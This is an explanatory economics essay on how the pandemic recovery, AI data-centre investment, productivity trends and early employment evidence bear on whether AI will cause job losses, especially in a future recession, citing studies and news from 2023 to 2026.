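American employers cut about 22 million jobs in March and April 2020. Payrolls began to grow again in May, the first month after the trough, whereas they kept shrinking for about eight months after the trough of June 2009. They returned to their February 2020 level by the middle of 2022, a little over two years after the trough, compared with nearly five years after the Great Recession.

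The forecast of lasting job losses was therefore wrong for the country as a whole, and the workers who seemed most at risk did well. By 2023 a larger share of American women aged 25 to 54 had jobs than ever before. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that pay rose fastest for the lowest earners, reversing at least a quarter of the growth since 1980 in the gap between high and low earners. Low-paid workers gained most in states where employers found it hardest to hire, and young people without a degree changed jobs more often. If machines had been replacing low-paid workers on a large scale, their pay would probably have lagged.

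Some automatable jobs disappeared between 2019 and 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly survey of occupations counted about a million fewer office and administrative workers, and fewer cashiers. Office jobs had been declining for years before the pandemic, though, so the drop does not show that the pandemic sped up the decline.

The recession was also a weak test of the forecasts. Nearly four-fifths of the Americans who were unemployed in April 2020 were on temporary layoff and expected their employers to call them back. Vaccines arrived within a year, so firms never faced the endless outbreaks that Leduc and Liu had in mind. The forecasts also left out much of the government spending that brought customers back. In *What If?*, Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, uses the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate that without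 the 2021 relief package, unemployment would have been about 0.9 percentage points higher at the peak of the effect. He notes that this model tends to show small responses, so the true effect may be larger.

The predictions were partly right, since firms did buy new technology. *The Pandemic Push*, by Christina Gathmann and colleagues (2024), combined a survey of German firms with official employment records. It found that about two in three firms had invested in digital technology because of the pandemic, mostly in hardware and software that let staff communicate and coordinate remotely. Firms that invested also trained more people, put fewer on short-time work and laid off fewer. Some of that difference probably reflects the kind of firm that invested, since an insurer can send its staff home with laptops and a restaurant cannot. But equipment for remote work is not automation investment.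 Worldwide purchases of industrial robots, which do count as automation, held steady in 2020 and jumped only in 2021, when orders were strong and workers were scarce.

Productivity growth also picked up, as the optimists would expect. American output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The difference adds up to about 5% by late 2026. It is unclear how much of this the pandemic caused, or whether machines contributed much. Workers who moved to better-paid jobs probably also moved to more productive firms, and many people started new businesses.

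### How much AI spending adds to GDP

AI investment can raise GDP in two ways. Building a data centre adds to spending while the work lasts, as building a motorway does, whether or not the centre is ever used. Once the centre is running, AI may help workers produce more per hour or may replace them.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that spending on data centres and the equipment inside them is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Benmelech and Zator estimate that spending on robots is less than 0.02% of GDP in rich countries, so the AI boom is more than a hundred times as large as a share of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects AI investment to average about 3.6% of GDP a year between 2025 and 2032, a larger share than the railway, electrification or telecoms booms took in their time. Only part of this spending is automation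 investment in the strict sense, because much AI helps people with their work rather than taking it over.

Unlike robot orders, the AI build-out is clearly large enough to lift demand in a slump. Yet Furman estimates that by the third quarter of 2026 it had raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 points. The effect is small because most of the money goes abroad. If a firm spends $100 on a data centre and $75 of that pays for servers from Asia, GDP rises by the remaining $25. Furman counts only spending above its 2015–2022 trend, which came to 1.3% of GDP. About 1 point of that paid for imports, which leaves 0.3% of GDP. The people who earn this money spend some of it, but in the model the Federal Reserve also raises interest rates, which holds back house building and other investment.

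Higher share prices have raised demand about as much as the building work has, because households that own shares feel richer and spend more. With this effect included, Furman's estimate of the boom's impact rises to 0.6% more GDP and 0.3 percentage points less unemployment.

Other estimates are much higher. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's earlier calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Edwards (2026), in *AI capex and the ‘wealth effect’ from tech stocks (like Nvidia)*, reported analysis by the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics that put AI investment at nearly a fifth of the past year's 2.2% growth, or about 0.4 points, and at a third, or about 0.7 points, once the effect of share prices was included. Furman's new figures cover a little over two years, so they come to less than 0.15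 points a year, or about 0.3 with share prices.

The 92% figure is so high partly because it leaves out imports. It also covers ordinary office computers and all business software, whether or not they are related to AI. It is a share of growth, so it looks large whenever total growth is modest. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that in the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

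Growth accounting also takes the rest of the economy as given. Furman pointed out in 2025 that without the AI boom interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and guessed that growth elsewhere might have made up about half of the loss. The figures since then are consistent with some crowding out. Private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and spending on new factories fell 22% in a year. High interest rates would explain some of that even without AI.

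The 0.3% is the best of these figures for judging what would have happened without the building work, but it comes from a single model, the one that tends to show small responses. On the other hand, Furman thinks the import share could be higher than the assumed 75%, which would make the effect even smaller.

The same spending would add more to GDP in a slump. The boom came when the Federal Reserve already considered the economy to be at full employment and inflation was above its target, so extra demand mainly led to higher interest rates. In Furman's model runs for the 2017 tax cuts, the cuts had raised GDP by about 1.6% by 2025 with interest rates on their actual path, but would have raised it by at most 0.7% if the Federal Reserve had followed its usual rule and raised rates further. After a deep recession, the central bank would have no reason to offset the spending. But most of the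 servers would still be imported, which would limit the gain in GDP, and firms would have to be willing to order them when sales were falling.

### Little sign of AI in productivity figures

The effect on productivity matters more in the long run. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had a small effect on productivity so far. They think the recent pickup mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI. They did find that memory chips and other supplies for data centres have become expensive enough to raise headline inflation.

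*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) compares industries by their exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the more exposed industries, such as finance and information, but it also did so before generative AI, and the gap has not clearly widened. If productivity growth sped up only in those industries, that would be better evidence of an AI effect than a rise in the national figure, which could have many causes.

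Firms have also not used AI for long, or very much. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that use was widespread but shallow. The executives believed that AI had raised productivity by more than their firms' measured gains. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, is more optimistic, having changed position in March 2026 after taking a large upward revision to the national data as a sign that gains from AI had begun to appear. Furman also sees signs of gains, but calls them "debatable and not large".

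The Federal Reserve economists had done most of their analysis by June 2026, and AI systems have improved a lot since. In the third quarter, output per hour in American business grew at an annual rate of 4.9%. One quarter proves little, since quarterly figures are volatile and the Bureau of Labor Statistics often revises them. But if AI is responsible, productivity should grow faster in the industries that use it most than in others over the next year or two.

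### Young workers in exposed jobs

Evidence on employment is more detailed. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), used payroll records from ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no sign of widespread job losses. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. For example, if both kinds of occupation had 100 young workers in 2022 and the less exposed kind now has 110, the most exposed kind has about 89.

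Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Dauth and colleagues found that German factories adjusted to robots in a similar way. The declines are in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment has held steady or grown where they mainly use it to help with tasks. Base pay has hardly changed.

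Brynjolfsson and colleagues released the first version of their paper in August 2025, and Fortune (2026) reported that it drew immediate criticism. One alternative explanation is interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, and technology firms that had hired heavily in the pandemic cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for each occupation's exposure to higher interest rates and remote work.

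They also concede that the gap shrinks when they control for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The earlier start is the hardest to reconcile with an AI explanation, because AI cannot have caused a decline that began before employers had it. They call their findings early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

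Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's household survey to study unemployment among new graduates in June, July and August 2026, the months when they look for work. Their unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one generally added nearly two points to the rate, but the rate's increase in 2026 was still not significant.

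Both studies could be right. A graduate who would have become a programmer but instead manages a shop is missing from the exposed occupation in the payroll data, but does not count as unemployed in the survey. Many young women likewise took other jobs when dial telephones reduced the need for operators. The survey also includes few recent graduates in any month, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment. The evidence so far suggests that AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, by an uncertain amount, and has not raised overall unemployment.

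### The American economy in late 2026

The United States is not in a recession, and the recovery from the last one ended years ago. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision to consumers and to AI and software investment. An index that uses GDP data to estimate the probability of a current recession fell to 3.5% in October, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Consumer prices were 3.8% higher than a year earlier, and economists still expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026).

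Hiring is much weaker than output. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of nearly 90,000, and the government revised its September and October figures down by 78,000. Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4.0%, because the labour force shrank by 178,000 people. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker noted that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, which by most estimates is enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is close to zero.

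Fast growth with hardly any new jobs looks like a jobless recovery, and AI could be one cause. Baker's explanation is that a country with few new workers cannot add many jobs. But if firms were competing for scarce workers, pay should be rising quickly, and PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports weak wage growth. Weak demand for workers is probably also a cause, and high interest rates could explain it as easily as AI.

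### Will the next recession bring AI layoffs?

Goldman Sachs research, reported by Human Resources Director in November 2026, suggests that wider job losses from AI will not come until a recession. The forecast is based on American routine jobs, which since 1990 have disappeared mostly in and around recessions. If employers treat AI in the same way, they will keep staff they no longer need until a recession and then lay them off.

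AI may fit this pattern better than robots do. First, the opportunity-cost view works best for changes that disrupt a firm but cost little to buy, and a firm that already pays for AI software needs no bank loan to reorganise around it. Second, an employer that wants fewer junior analysts can now stop hiring and wait for some to leave, but fewer people quit in a recession, so an employer that still wants to shrink has to dismiss people. Nobody has yet tested this for AI.

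The pandemic is the main evidence against the forecast. In 2020, Ding and Saenz Molina reasoned the same way from the Great Recession, but the jobs came back. The pattern is based on only three American recessions. Graetz and Michaels did not find it across 17 rich countries, and the narrowing gap between women's and men's employment explains much of the slowdown in American recoveries. Cheap technology also does not always spread faster in bad times. British firms, for example, adopted broadband more slowly in 2008–2009. Baslandze and colleagues found that the gains from AI seem to come mainly from new products and higher sales rather than from cutting costs, though a firm with falling sales might well focus more on costs.

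A recession would probably bring some AI layoffs, because some employers will have been putting them off. There is little basis for predicting how many. How long the losses last would depend a good deal on how quickly demand returns. Demand returned quickly in 2021 but not after 2009. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes how a recession and AI layoffs could worsen each other, as cautious firms hire less, consumers cut spending and growth slows. This resembles the argument that firms lose customers when workers lose wages. At present, AI investment and rising share prices are instead supporting growth.

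Those supports could disappear. In Furman's simulation, ending the data-centre boom and erasing the gains in AI shares would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which is far from a recession. Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, a presentation for the Economic Policy Institute, gets a similar figure from share prices alone. If they fell from 40 times companies' earnings to 30, households would lose about $10 trillion. If households spent 2 cents less for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $200 billion, or roughly 0.65% of GDP. Bivens adds that the real effect might be smaller or take more than a year.

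Neither calculation includes trouble at lenders, which turned the housing crash into the Great Recession. Furman lists the financial system among the things the model handles badly. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that the largest technology companies' investment will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. These firms are turning to leases, private loans and separate companies that carry the debt, which makes it harder to see who would bear the losses.

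A recession that began with an AI bust would be unlike the earlier ones. In 2009 firms cancelled robot orders, so those robots replaced no workers. After an AI bust, the data centres would still be there, with fewer customers, and their owners might cut prices to fill them, as telecoms companies did with their spare capacity after the crash of 2001. Firms could then buy labour-saving software at a discount just as they were laying people off. But AI companies would also find it harder to raise money for better systems, so the technology might improve more slowly.
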